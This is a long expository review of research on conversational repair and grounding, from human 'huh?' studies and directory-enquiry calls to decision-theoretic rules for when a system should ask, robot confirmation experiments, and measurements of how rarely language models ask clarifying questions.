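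The recordings show the same trade-off. Open requests averaged 3.7 written characters, restricted requests 10.4 and offers 13.0. The speaker's reply, relative to the length of the original utterance, was longest after an open request and shortest after an offer (χ² = 50.7, p < 0.00001). The listener's share of the work therefore grew as the question became more specific (χ² = 74.4, p < 0.0000001). Dingemanse and colleagues found no significant difference between the languages in this pattern (p = 0.86). A sample of this size would probably have revealed any large difference, though smaller ones could exist.

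They call this the division of labour principle. Alongside it they propose a specificity principle, which holds that listeners choose the most specific format they can. To test it, they estimated how likely a listener was to use an open request rather than a restricted request or an offer in different circumstances:

| Circumstances | Probability of an open request |
|---|---|
| None of those below | 39% |
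| Noise during the utterance | 78% |
| Someone else talking at the same time | 76% |
| Listener busy with another activity | 76% |
| Relatively long utterance | 31% |
| Other talk between the utterance and the request | 16% |
| Utterance was an answer, not a question | 9% |

People mostly said "huh?" when they had probably missed too much to ask a more specific question. They also became more specific if their first attempt failed. The probability of an open request like "huh?" fell to 17.4% when an earlier open request had failed. Schegloff and colleagues had noticed the same tendency in English. One listener, told that someone's cousin "teaches there", asked "Where", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?"

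Still, a baseline of 39% is high for a last resort. Some of those listeners may have missed the whole utterance for reasons the researchers couldn't code, such as daydreaming, but others may have preferred the easy option.

A third principle, conservation, concerns the total effort a repair takes. If every turn were equally long, a listener's question and the speaker's reply would together take twice as long as the utterance they repaired. In fact the original utterance was about 1.2 times as long as the whole repair. But turns are rarely equal, since so many questions are just "huh?", so Dingemanse and colleagues made a more informative comparison by matching repairs with randomly chosen utterances. The repairs were on average 1.7 times as long as those utterances, which suggests that people fit the size of a repair to the size of the problem.

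### Whether specific questions save work

These results bear on the dispute between Clark and Davies about whether people save joint effort or only their own. A listener who cared only about his own effort could say "huh?" every time and leave the speaker to work out the problem. People often do more than that, which Dingemanse and colleagues see as partly altruistic. They take their results as support for the principle of least collaborative effort.

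The evidence against pure laziness is stronger than the evidence for joint saving. The length of a repair relative to the original utterance did not vary with the format of the request. On that measure, a listener who asks a specific question takes over some of the speaker's work, but the total stays about the same. This comparison may understate the saving from specific questions, because people use the formats in different circumstances. Measuring the saving properly would require knowing how long the repair would have been if the same listener had said "huh?" at the same moment.

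Length also doesn't measure the mental effort of forming a good guess. And a listener may have selfish reasons to be specific, since "You mean Joe?" is likely to get him a quick answer and shows that he was paying attention.

Dingemanse, Blythe and Dirksmeyer (2014), in *Formats for other-initiation of repair across languages*, argue that people consider more than saving effort when they choose a format. The choice also conveys something about who is to blame and how much the listener knows. "Who?" can imply that the speaker should have been clearer, while "huh?" leaves the question of blame fairly open and "sorry?" accepts it. In a collection of 1,300 English repairs, Schegloff found only 30 that used an apology, 23 of them from institutional settings.

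Some languages let a listener ask for clarification more precisely than English does. Bequia Creole, spoken in the Caribbean, has one form of "who?" for a name the listener didn't hear, another for a name that could belong to several people, and a third for a name the listener doesn't recognise. In Murrinh-Patha, an Australian language, a man listening to a story about someone reaching into a hole asked a one-word question meaning roughly "what animal?" The storytellers told him it was a king brown snake.

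### What people ask about

In *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, Purver, Ginzburg and Healey (2001) searched about 150,000 words of transcripts from the British National Corpus, taking 200 turns from each of 59 conversations. Clarification requests made up just under 4% of sentences in everyday talk and just under 3% when the count also included settings such as classrooms and business meetings.

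The most common requests for repair were conventional forms such as "what?" and "pardon?" (31%) and repeated fragments such as "Two people?" (29%). Questions that spelled out the problem, such as "What do you mean?", made up 14%, and short questions such as "who?" made up 13%.

Purver and colleagues also worked out what each request was for, using the replies to settle doubtful cases. Nearly half were meant to check what the speaker was asserting or asking, 35% to check which words the speaker had used, and about 15% to find out what a word or name referred to. A single researcher did all the coding, so the exact proportions are less certain than the broad pattern.

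A repeated fragment can serve any of these purposes, and people sometimes answer the wrong one. When an old ropeworker mentioned spunyarn, his listener asked "Spunyarn?" and he replied "Spunyarn, yes". The listener learned that it was a kind of tarred rope only after asking "What's spunyarn?", a more explicit question that would have saved a turn if asked first.

People rarely go back to something unclear once the conversation has moved on. Nearly four in five requests for repair concerned the sentence immediately before, and over 96% concerned one of the last four.

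These rates are a poor target for a typed assistant, since the third of requests that check which words someone used would mostly disappear.

### Letting unclear talk pass

Counts of repair leave out the times when people could have asked and didn't. In *We're running out of fuel*, Elder and Beaver (2022) say that whether someone repairs a misunderstanding depends on whether they have noticed it, how much it matters and how hard it would be to put right.

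The paper's title comes from Avianca Flight 52, which crashed near New York in 1990. The first officer told air traffic control, "We're running out of fuel", and the controller said "Okay". The first officer had not used the standard words for declaring an emergency, so the controller didn't treat the flight as one. Each apparently believed the other understood, so neither had a reason to start a repair until it was too late.

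In other cases, people notice a misunderstanding but let it stand. Clark once ordered English breakfast tea in a café, and when the server asked, "That was Earl Grey?", he said "Right". He later explained that speakers may accept a misunderstanding because it seems "too trivial, disrupting, or embarrassing to correct". Correcting the server would have taken a few more words and drawn attention to her mistake, and the tea presumably didn't matter enough to him.

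Rank can make correcting someone much harder. Elder and Beaver cite a Japanese cargo flight that crashed shortly after take-off. The junior crew had not questioned the captain's faulty handling of the controls, and one analysis attributes their silence to norms of deference towards superiors. Such explanations are difficult to confirm after a crash, but a junior officer would plausibly find "Are you sure?" harder to say to a captain than to a friend.

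Politeness also affects how people ask for repair. Dingemanse, Blythe and Dirksmeyer report that Korean speakers may choose an open request over a more specific one because it is more polite. In Norwegian conversations, people often treated a problem of understanding as a problem of hearing, which is easier to fix and less likely to offend. Studies of German officials talking to citizens found that the usual preference for specific questions could be reversed.

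Sometimes people wait to ask for clarification because they expect later talk to make things clear. In a Lego task, one player proposed "something with some bridges", and the others agreed and started looking for arches without asking what she meant. People working in a foreign language may have particular reason to let things go. *The discursive accomplishment of normality* (Firth, 1996) describes how non-native speakers made their business conversations in English appear normal. A conversation may therefore sound smooth even when someone didn't understand a good deal of it.

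Elder and Beaver also discuss a 2016 experiment by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, who found that people were less likely to start a repair when they knew they were talking to a chatbot. One participant ignored the bot's question "Might?" and changed the subject. Corti and Gillespie suggest that people make less effort to build common ground with a partner they think can't take their point of view. The chatbot, Cleverbot, was far less capable than current assistants, so people may now behave differently. If people still start fewer repairs with chatbots, an assistant has even less reason than a person would to treat silence as a sign of understanding.

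### Choosing a question for an assistant

None of these studies tested how an AI assistant should ask for clarification, so applying them to one is an inference. They suggest that an assistant that needs to ask should offer a plausible interpretation for confirmation if it has one. If it doesn't, it should ask about the specific part that is unclear. It should ask an open question only when it can make little sense of the request.

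If a user asks an AI to "clean up my desktop", the reply "What do you mean?" would make the user rewrite the request without knowing what was wrong with it. This is more work than answering "huh?" in speech, where repeating the sentence is often enough. "Clean it up how?" would at least identify the unclear part. If the AI asked "Should I sort the files into folders and delete nothing?", the user could type "yes".

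The human evidence for this ordering has limits. Dingemanse and colleagues measured how people ask for repair and how long the repairs are, but not whether a specific question leads to better understanding than a vague one. They studied only relaxed talk among family and friends, and the German and Norwegian findings suggest that people may choose differently in more formal settings.

Clark's tea order is a more direct warning. The server asked the kind of question that the ordering favours, but she got his tea wrong because he found it easier to agree than to correct her. A user who is busy or not reading closely might approve an assistant's guess in the same way. When two interpretations are both likely and one of them is risky, a question that names both may be safer. Dingemanse, Blythe and Dirksmeyer note that people ask such questions, for example "the one sitting or the one walking?",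 and that these questions put less pressure on either person. The user also can't answer "Should I sort the files or delete them?" with an absent-minded "yes".

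## Telephone operators, voice systems and robots: when confirming is worth the cost

Repeating what a speaker said is much better evidence of having heard it correctly than an absent-minded "yes". People do this routinely when a small error would make the exchange useless, as with a telephone number. In 1987, Clark and Schaefer studied calls to British directory enquiries, where operators looked up numbers for the public. Clark and Brennan report that callers repeated the number over 70% of the time. Operators often did the same with the names, towns and street addresses that callers gave them.

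The operators always split numbers of seven or more digits into instalments, using the usual groups, which are short enough to repeat from memory. In another recorded conversation, a speaker gives an address as "forty-nine Skipton Place" and the listener repeats "Forty-one". The speaker says "Nine", and the listener then gets it right. If the listener had just said "okay", neither would have known about the mistake. People also spell things out when the spelling matters, as when a man named James Persian-Omo explained that it was "Persian like the carpet" and "Omo like the detergent".

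Clark and Brennan take such habits as a sign that the grounding criterion, the standard of understanding people aim for, changes with their purpose. The 70% figure fits this view but can't establish it alone, since they give no comparable figure for calls in which a wrong digit mattered less. Callers may also have repeated the digits to remember them while writing them down. Traum cites work by Marilyn Walker showing that apparently redundant remarks can help people with limited memory do a task better.

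In air traffic control, pilots must read back the safety-critical parts of a clearance, such as an assigned altitude, and the controller must listen and correct any difference. This applies even when pilots are certain they heard correctly, which is sensible because someone who has misheard a number usually feels certain too. But readback helps only if the controller notices the error. A controller who expects to hear the right altitude can miss a wrong one, and the pilot will then take the lack of correction as agreement.

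More confirmations can't remove this risk entirely. Traum points to proofs that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief over a noisy channel. People therefore have to stop checking at some point, and a reasonable guide to when is how serious a mistake would be.

### Building the checks into machines

Early computer systems often left all the checking to the user. *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) describes a user, Don, who wants to copy two files into a directory called "public" so that his supervisor can review them, but has forgotten to create the directory. The computer copies his report into a new file named "public", then overwrites it with his budget. It displays only its usual prompt after each command, and Don discovers the loss later.

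The computer's rules allowed only one reading of the command, but the result for Don was the same as if it had silently guessed wrong. Brennan notes that users of such systems soon learned to list a directory's contents after copying, moving or deleting anything. She thinks graphical interfaces are easier to use largely because they provide this evidence automatically. Someone who drags a file into a folder can see where it went and drag it out again.

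A system that takes part in dialogue also needs to keep track of what the two sides have established. Traum's model does this with seven grounding acts, which either participant can perform:

| Act | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiate | Starts a new unit of content | "Move the boxcar to Corning" |
| Continue | Adds related content to the unit | "and load it with oranges" |
| Acknowledge | Shows or claims understanding | "ok" |
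| Repair | Corrects a possible misunderstanding | "No, the tanker" |
| Request repair | Signals a lack of understanding | "Which boxcar?" |
| Request acknowledgement | Asks for a sign of understanding | "Did you get that?" |
| Cancel | Abandons the unit | "Never mind" |

Each act moves the unit from one state to another. A user who types "clean up my desktop" starts a unit that needs an acknowledgement. If the system asks "Clean it up how?", the user has to make a repair. When the user replies "sort the files into folders", the unit needs an acknowledgement again, and the system grounds it by saying "OK, sorting them now". Either side can still reopen the unit for a while afterwards.

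The model has no degrees of grounding, so "OK" grounds the unit as fully as a detailed paraphrase does. A machine built strictly to the model could say "OK" to everything and record that it had understood everything perfectly.

As a remedy, Brennan and Eric Hulteen proposed in 1995 that a spoken system match its feedback to the level of understanding it had reached. A user who hears "I didn't hear you" knows to speak more clearly, while one who hears "Which Smith do you mean?" knows that the system heard her words and needs a first name. A general error message would leave the user to work out which to do.

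Designers of voice systems also distinguish explicit from implicit confirmation. Suppose a caller asks a booking system for a train to Leeds. With explicit confirmation, the system asks, "You want to go to Leeds, is that right?" and waits for an answer. With implicit confirmation, it includes the city in its next question, "What time do you want to leave for Leeds?" This saves a turn if the system heard correctly, but if it misheard, the caller has to notice the wrong city in a question about departure time and object to it.

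An assistant that says "I'll sort these into folders and delete nothing" and then starts work is using something like implicit confirmation. The user can object, but only if she reads the message in time. Explicit confirmation can also fail, because people may agree without understanding, just to continue. Traum complains of computers that make people click "okay" on an incomprehensible message before they can go on.

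### A rule for when to ask

Tim Paek, then a psychologist at Stanford, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research treated the choice between asking and acting as a decision under uncertainty. In *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* (Paek and Horvitz, 1999), they point out that asking someone to repeat a remark may be little trouble compared with carrying on and having to backtrack later. They wanted a system to weigh that trade-off each time instead of following a fixed script.

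A simplified version of their reasoning needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the assistant's preferred interpretation is wrong.
- C is the cost of acting on a wrong interpretation.
- q is the cost of asking, including the user's time and irritation.
- r is the chance that the interpretation is still wrong after the user has answered.

If the assistant acts immediately, the expected cost of a mistake is pC. If it asks, the user pays q for certain, and the expected cost of a mistake falls to rC. Asking is therefore better when pC is greater than q + rC, or

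(p − r)C > q.

The assistant should ask when the answer would prevent a greater expected loss than the question causes. The table applies this rule to two versions of the desktop request, using invented numbers and measuring every loss in the user's time.

| | Sorting files into folders | Deleting files with no backup |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error before asking (p) | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of error after an answer (r) | 2% | 0.5% |
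| Cost of an error (C) | 1 minute to undo | 10 hours to recreate the files |
| Expected loss prevented, (p − r)C | 11 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Cost of asking (q) | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Better choice | Sort without asking | Ask |

The assistant should ask about the deletion even though it is ten times less likely to have misunderstood. If r stays the same, it can sort the files without asking whenever it is at least 73% sure of its interpretation, but it needs to be about 99.5% sure before it deletes them. A single confidence threshold for all tasks would therefore make the assistant ask too often about sorting or too rarely about deleting.

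The value of a question also depends on how carefully the user answers. If she types "yes" without reading, then r equals p and the question achieves nothing, however high the stakes. If she pays slightly more attention, asking can be worthwhile but still not enough protection. For example, if she caught only one wrong deletion in twenty, the question would take 15 seconds and save 36 on average, but the expected loss from the remaining errors would be over 11 minutes.

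The assistant can do better by lowering C. If it moves the files to a folder from which the user can restore them in a minute, a 2% chance of error loses the user about one second on average, so the assistant has little reason to ask. Brennan sees this advantage in graphical interfaces, where people can easily undo their actions. Because the rule compares asking with acting, an assistant that applied it mechanically might overlook a safer way to act.

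### Choosing what to ask

Most real requests have more than two possible meanings, and a system can ask about them in several ways. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) describes Quartet, the design behind two prototypes. The Bayesian Receptionist handled requests people make at the front desks of Microsoft buildings, and Presenter moved through PowerPoint slides in response to speech.

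Quartet estimates how likely communication is to have failed at each of four levels, which resemble Clark and Schaefer's states of understanding:

- At the channel level, the question is whether the person is paying attention to the system.
- At the signal level, it is whether the system identified the words.
- At the intention level, it is whether the system recognised what the person wanted.
- At the conversation level, it is whether the two are still engaged in the same activity.

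The system makes these estimates with Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of something the system can't observe, such as a visitor's goal, from evidence that includes the recognised words, the speech recogniser's confidence and whether the visitor is facing the camera. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, a measure of how good the outcome is likely to be.

In one example, a visitor says, "I'm here to visit Fred Smith. Can you contact him?" The speech recogniser turns the last part into "way you contact in", but the visitor's goal is still clear enough for the Receptionist to reply that it will call Fred Smith right away. It doesn't ask about the garbled words, because repairing them wouldn't change what it does.

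Another visitor mentions a friend on the third floor and asks whether to call him or whether the Receptionist can get him. The speech recogniser does badly, and the Receptionist wrongly rates a request for directions as the most likely goal, with a probability of about one half. Instead of acting on that guess, it says it may not have heard properly and asks the visitor to repeat the request.

When a visitor stumbles over "how do I get to building 25?", the Receptionist rates a request for a shuttle as slightly more likely than a request for directions. It chooses its question by calculating the value of information. For each possible question, it considers the possible answers, finds the best action after each, and weights the results by how likely the answers are. A question is worth more when its answers would lead to different actions. Here the Receptionist asks, "Did you want directions?",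 because the answer would distinguish between the two most likely requests.

Calculating this exactly would mean considering every possible sequence of questions, so the system looks only one question ahead. In *A Computational Architecture for Conversation*, Horvitz and Paek also use the value of information to control the Receptionist's questions. The method suits the desktop request, where an assistant may be unsure whether the user wants folders by date or by project, and whether she wants anything deleted. If it can ask only one question, it should ask about deletion, even if it is less certain about the folders.

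Paek and Horvitz also penalise each further question about the same request more heavily. The penalty for one question may be slight, but they expect it to rise quickly, perhaps exponentially, as questions accumulate. In a simulated conversation with Presenter, the user keeps rejecting what the system does. At first, the best option is to ask the user to confirm the system's best guess. After the third turn, "troubleshoot" becomes the better option, so the system stops guessing and suggests ways to fix the underlying problem. If that fails too, it apologises and ends the conversation.

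This seems right for people as well as machines. Someone who has said "no" to three guesses has good reason to doubt that a fourth will be better.

### Where the probabilities and costs came from

How well the rule works depends on the accuracy of the numbers in it. For the Receptionist, Paek and Horvitz interviewed three Microsoft receptionists, videotaped people talking to them, and asked the receptionists to estimate how likely different goals were in different circumstances. The researchers built the early networks by hand around factors that earlier studies had found important, and later began to adjust them using data from users.

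Paek and Horvitz took some of the costs from a questionnaire. They asked 104 people at Stanford to imagine that a receptionist had not understood them and to rate different replies. Respondents significantly preferred "I'm sorry, can you repeat that?" to "I'm sorry, I need more information" (t = 9.86, p < 0.0001). Paek and Horvitz suggest that elaborating is more work than repeating. The result could also reflect politeness, since a request to repeat doesn't imply that the visitor left something out.

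This kind of result led them to the troubling conclusion that a system might do better to pretend it had not heard, if people find hearing problems less annoying than problems of understanding. The Norwegian conversations showed that some people do this with each other. But a visitor who thinks the system misheard her will probably repeat the same words more clearly, when she needs to choose different ones. The pretence also conflicts with another of their hypotheses, that people prefer questions that identify exactly what is unclear. It would be even less useful to a typed assistant, which can't plausibly claim to have misheard.

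Paek and Horvitz illustrate these systems with sample dialogues but do not report a trial against simpler rules. The dialogues show that the method can produce sensible questions, but not how often it does. The approach also depends on the system estimating its uncertainty accurately. If it assigns a 99% probability to an interpretation that is wrong half the time, it will fail to ask when it should, even though the rest of its calculation is correct.

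### Predicting which calls will fail

Horvitz and Paek later estimated probabilities from records of what had actually happened. Horvitz and Paek (2007), in *Complementary computing*, studied VoiceDialer, a Microsoft system that took spoken requests for any of over 20,000 names in the company's directory. They had logs of about 60,000 calls covering roughly a year:

| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
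| System recognised the name and connected the call | 45% |
| Caller pressed a key to reach an operator | 25% |
| Caller hung up | 13% |
| System made too many mistakes and transferred the call | 12% |
| System decided the name was not in the directory and transferred the call | 6% |

Horvitz and Paek say that the system succeeded in 66% of the calls in which people neither hung up nor asked for an operator. The shares in the table give a rate of about 71%, but by either figure close to a third of these callers failed to get through without help.

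VoiceDialer transferred callers after a fixed number of steps or mistakes. Horvitz and Paek wanted to transfer them as soon as the evidence suggested that doing so would save time. They used machine learning to predict the outcome and length of each call from what had happened so far. The evidence included how many times the caller had tried to give the name, whether the system had asked for a spelling, and whether the caller had pressed a key instead of speaking. It also included the speech recogniser's confidence scores for its list of possible names, and how those scores changed between attempts.

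Under the basic rule, the system should transfer a caller to an operator when her expected remaining time with the machine is longer than the current wait for an operator. The expected time with the machine includes any later wait for an operator, since she may fail with the machine and need one anyway.

Suppose a call has an even chance of succeeding in 20 more seconds and will otherwise fail after 40. If the wait for an operator is w seconds, staying with the system takes an average of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (40 + w), or 30 + 0.5w, seconds. This is longer than w when w is under a minute, so the system should transfer the caller when the queue is short and keep trying when it is longer, although its chance of recognising the name is the same in both cases.

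Recent data mattered because VoiceDialer's recognition got worse when employees left, new ones arrived and nobody updated the system's guidance on pronouncing their names. A policy that learned from recent calls could respond by transferring callers earlier.

The basic version counts only time. It assumes that operators give accurate help immediately, that callers don't hang up and that one transfer doesn't noticeably lengthen the queue. Horvitz and Paek add frustration and lost customers in a fuller version. Earlier, *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004) combined predictions of failing calls with models of how queues build up. Both papers test the policies on logged calls, so they estimate what would have happened and don't show how callers would have reacted.

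An assistant's logs could provide similar evidence, such as how often users undo its work after a certain kind of request. But an assistant's failures can be harder to detect than failed phone calls, which usually leave a clear trace. If an assistant deletes the wrong files and the user doesn't notice for a month, the log may record a success.

### Robots that say "Got it"

People can also be wrong about whether a machine has understood them. Chai, She and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, using a small robot that could recognise only some of the objects in front of it.

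A participant and the robot faced a table holding ten everyday objects, six of which had secret names. The participant had to teach the robot these names, such as Eric for the orange bottle. The task ended when the participant believed they both understood which name belonged to which object. The researchers stopped it if the robot had learned nothing new for three minutes.

In half the dialogues the robot made little effort and only accepted or rejected what the person said, with replies such as "Got it". In the other half it also described what it had perceived, as in "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric." The researchers set the share of objects it failed to recognise at 10% or 30% in the easier conditions and 60% or 90% in the harder ones. The 24 participants each did four tasks, making 96 dialogues.

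| | Robot recognised most objects | Robot recognised few objects |
|---|---|---|
| Brief replies: person believed the task was complete | 17 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Descriptive replies: person believed the task was complete | 6 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Brief replies: names correct in completed tasks | 3.5 of 6 | 2.4 of 6 |
| Descriptive replies: names correct in completed tasks | 3.7 of 6 | 3.7 of 6 |

When the robot gave brief replies, people were more than twice as likely to believe they had succeeded. Yet in the harder condition, people who believed they had succeeded had taught it, on average, fewer than half the names. "Got it" had the form of positive evidence of understanding, and people reasonably took it that way, but it didn't show which bottle the robot had identified.

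Chai and colleagues argue that the descriptions revealed mistakes and so stopped people from finishing too soon. This is probably part of the explanation, but the descriptions also mentioned new objects, which made it harder for the robot to identify what people were referring to. In the harder condition, its accuracy was 74% with brief replies and 61% with descriptive ones. Some of the unfinished tasks may have stalled because the robot misidentified what people were referring to, not because people had become more cautious. This explanation is weaker for the easier condition, where the gap in accuracy was much smaller, 65% against 61%.

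Descriptions alone didn't produce reliable understanding either. People who heard them still declared success with more than two names wrong on average, and the overall effect of effort on the number of correct names was marginally significant (p = 0.083).

The researchers then repeated the 53 unfinished tasks with a person correcting the robot's language processing. Among the 28 that participants now considered complete, descriptions led to more correct names when the robot recognised few objects, an average of 4.5 against 3.25 for brief replies. When it recognised most objects, brief replies did about as well. Describing its interpretation therefore seems most useful when the machine and the person perceive the situation differently, which is also when the person is least able to guess what has gone wrong.

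### Confirming when mistakes are serious

A robot that confirms everything can also be tiring. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would accept the extra effort when mistakes were more serious.

Thirty-two participants each worked with a robot called Tiago on two tasks. In the low-stakes task, they stocked a pretend grocery shelf. In the high-stakes task, they prepared a pretend injection for a critically ill patient while a timer counted down from ten minutes. A language model, GPT-4o, controlled what Tiago said and did. Another robot gave Tiago some instructions in fixed, indirect wording, so every participant saw Tiago respond to the same requests.

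The researchers divided participants into four groups of eight. Tiago interpreted requests correctly for two groups and made plausible mistakes for the other two, such as treating "Can you...?" as a question about its abilities. With one group in each pair, Tiago asked for confirmation before acting, for example by checking whether a test tube should go in the middle of the table, and with the other it simply acted. Zhang and colleagues call these explicit and implicit responses. Their implicit response is closer to a silent guess than to a voice system's implicit confirmation, because the robot didn't restate its interpretation in precise terms.

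Participants rated how well they and Tiago understood each other and how much effort they had put into communicating. Only correct interpretation significantly affected their ratings of mutual understanding, which tended to be high if the robot did what they wanted and low if it didn't. Confirmation had no reliable effect on these ratings (p = 0.096).

The effort ratings fit the expected-cost rule better. In the low-stakes task, confirming added some effort when the robot was right and saved more when it was wrong. The statistical model estimates how far each condition shifted people towards reporting more effort, relative to the correct robot that simply acted. The estimates are 1.2 for the correct robot that confirmed, about 1.5 for the mistaken robot that confirmed and 3.9 for the mistaken robot that simply acted.

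The apparent saving depends on an interaction that just missed significance (p = 0.061). Four of the model's predictors, including confirmation and the stakes of the task, have the same standard error of 0.002, while the standard errors of the others range from 0.8 to 1.9. Ratings from 32 people on a five-point scale seem unlikely to yield such precision, and a problem in fitting the model may have produced it. The very small p-values for those four predictors are therefore weak evidence.

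The robot that asked for confirmation also used precise descriptions of objects, while the other repeated the participant's own wording, so some of the difference in effort might come from the wording rather than the confirmation. Each robot was also either consistently right or consistently wrong about the key requests, whereas people usually have to decide how far to trust an assistant that is right most of the time.

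The interviews show why the same question could be welcome in one task and irritating in the other. In the shelf-stocking task, one participant whose robot was always right wanted to "press a skip button" when it asked for confirmation. Another started giving very precise instructions to avoid the questions, which made talking to the robot more laborious. In the medical task, participants generally valued the checks. One whose robot never asked for confirmation did their own check by asking it where the 30 grams of powder was before telling it to fetch any.

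The ratings show only a small change of this kind. Confirmation added an estimated 1.2 to people's effort ratings in the low-stakes task and about 0.95 in the high-stakes one. Most of the evidence that people want more confirmation when the stakes are high therefore comes from the interviews. Some of the people who said so had worked with a robot that never confirmed anything, so they were judging a behaviour that the researchers described to them afterwards. Six participants also said the stakes hadn't affected them because they knew it was a simulation.

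Zhang and colleagues recommend that robots confirm in high-stakes tasks even when they are likely to be right. The person preparing the injection can't see how confident the robot is, so she has to keep watching its arm until it shows that it has identified the right box of powder. A confirmation can spare her that effort even when it corrects nothing. The expected-cost rule leaves out this benefit because it covers only the risk that the machine has misunderstood, so it may rule out a question that is very unlikely to reveal an error.

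## Conversation data on how often language models check understanding

The Bayesian Receptionist's designers gave it a procedure for deciding when a question was worth asking. A large language model has no such separate procedure unless a developer adds one. How often it asks depends on its training and instructions, and researchers measure this by counting the questions in its conversations. Omar Shaikh, a computer scientist at Stanford, led two studies that later work often cites.

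### Putting a model in the expert's place

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compares messages written by GPT-3.5 with those people wrote at the same points in recorded conversations. The researchers used 100 conversations of each of three kinds, in which the person in the more expert role taught English, gave emotional support, or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point, with an instruction such as "Roleplay a therapist", and had it write the next message.

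They counted three "grounding acts". A clarification checks what the other person meant, as when a student said she was like the president of her class and the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up asks for more about something already understood, such as "Are you happy about the new position?" An acknowledgement, such as "I see", counted only if the message did nothing else. Putting "OK" in front of a question can help distinguish a clarification from a follow-up. "OK, are you happy about the new position?" sounds natural, but "OK, do you mean a head girl?" sounds odd because "OK" implies that the speaker already understood.

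GPT-4 labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' own fairly well. The table shows the percentage of messages containing each act.

| | Emotional support | Teaching | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups, people | 27.9 | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| Follow-ups, GPT-3.5 | 10.8 | 11.6 | 1.7 |
| Acknowledgements, people | 12.9 | 16.6 | 6.1 |
| Acknowledgements, GPT-3.5 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
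| Clarifications, people | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Clarifications, GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model produced 77.5% fewer grounding acts than people on average. A simple average of the nine reductions in the table is about 73%, so the reported figure is roughly right, but the individual results vary widely. In teaching, the model asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers. In persuasion, the model used no clarifications, but this means little because people hardly used any either.

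Most of the missing acts were also not checks on understanding. In a sample of 160 places where a person had used one of the acts and the model had not, 44% of the faults the researchers recorded were failures to show empathy through an acknowledgment such as "I see", and only 17% were missing clarifications. Someone in distress may badly need such an acknowledgment, but it would do little for a user who wants a desktop cleaned up.

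### Asking often and asking in the right place

The percentages in the table are base rates, which measure how often an act occurs. A supporter who ended every message with a question would have a very high base rate but would soon annoy the person they were helping. So Shaikh and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa to measure whether the model used each act in the same places as the person had. Kappa is 0 when two sets of choices agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they match perfectly.

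Agreement between the model and people was poor, averaging 0.11 for follow-ups and for acknowledgements, and almost exactly 0 for clarifications. People don't fully agree with one another on such choices either, and their agreement averaged about 0.38 when the researchers measured it on the emotional support conversations. That is a more sensible target than 1, but the model still fell well short of it.

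The researchers then told the model what it had been doing wrong and instructed it to clarify when necessary, ask follow-up questions and acknowledge feelings. In the emotional support conversations, the share of its messages with a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, which was 1.5 times the human supporters' share. The share with a clarification rose from zero to 1.2%, but the model's agreement with people on when to clarify was slightly worse than chance.

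Shaikh and colleagues conclude that prompting made the model clarify and follow up too often without making it much better at judging when to do so. That is fair for clarifications, which matter most here, but it understates the improvement for follow-ups, where the model's agreement with people more than doubled, from 0.12 to 0.26, compared with 0.36 between people.

### How preference training discouraged questions

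After a chat model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies to the same message, one marked as better, and becomes more likely to produce replies like that one.

To see what each stage did, the researchers put a small open model, Mistral 7B, through both stages and saved ten versions during each. They reran the emotional support test on every version. Fine-tuning had no clear effect on how well the model's choices matched people's. During preference training, agreement fell steadily for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89.

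The preference data are a likely reason. In UltraFeedback, the dataset the researchers used, 18.4% of the rejected replies contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones. Each comparison is between two single replies, so a question gets no credit for the better answer it would have led to.

According to the study's summary, this training reduces grounding acts, but the evidence is stronger that it changes where they occur than how often. After preference training, Mistral's follow-ups fell from 20% to 16% of messages, while its acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19% and its clarifications from 0.5% to 0.9%. In a second family of models, trained on preferences collected from people, the acts became less frequent, by an average of 7% with one training method and 12% with the other. Agreement with people on where the acts belong fell by about 40% with both methods.

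### What happened in real chats

GPT-3.5 was continuing other people's conversations in that experiment, so nobody had to deal with its replies. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) instead uses logs of people using assistants for their own purposes. Two of its three sources, WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, contain chats with OpenAI's models. WildChat's users got free access in return for sharing their conversations. The third source, MultiWOZ, contains conversations between crowdworkers, one of whom played an assistant helping with tasks such as finding and booking a hotel.

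The WildChat transcripts are now old. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) dates them between April 2023 and May 2024 and lists GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 as the main models.

A language model labelled each turn again with a longer list of acts. The figures are percentages of that participant's turns, except in the last row.

| | Assistant is a language model | Assistant is a person |
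|---|---|---|
| User clarifies | 6 | 3 |
| Assistant clarifies | 2 | 2 |
| User repairs a misunderstanding | 18 | 3 |
| User rewords an earlier request | 5 | 4 |
| Assistant gives more than the user reasonably asked for | 45 | 5 |
| Follow-ups by users for each one by assistants | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Repair here mostly means third-position repair, as when a user receives Python code and replies that she meant JavaScript. Some users instead gave up on the conversation and started a new one. Among WildChat users with more than one session, 10.7% of sessions began by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour. Shaikh and colleagues count these as restarts after a failure, although a user who liked one story might also submit a slightly different request to get another.

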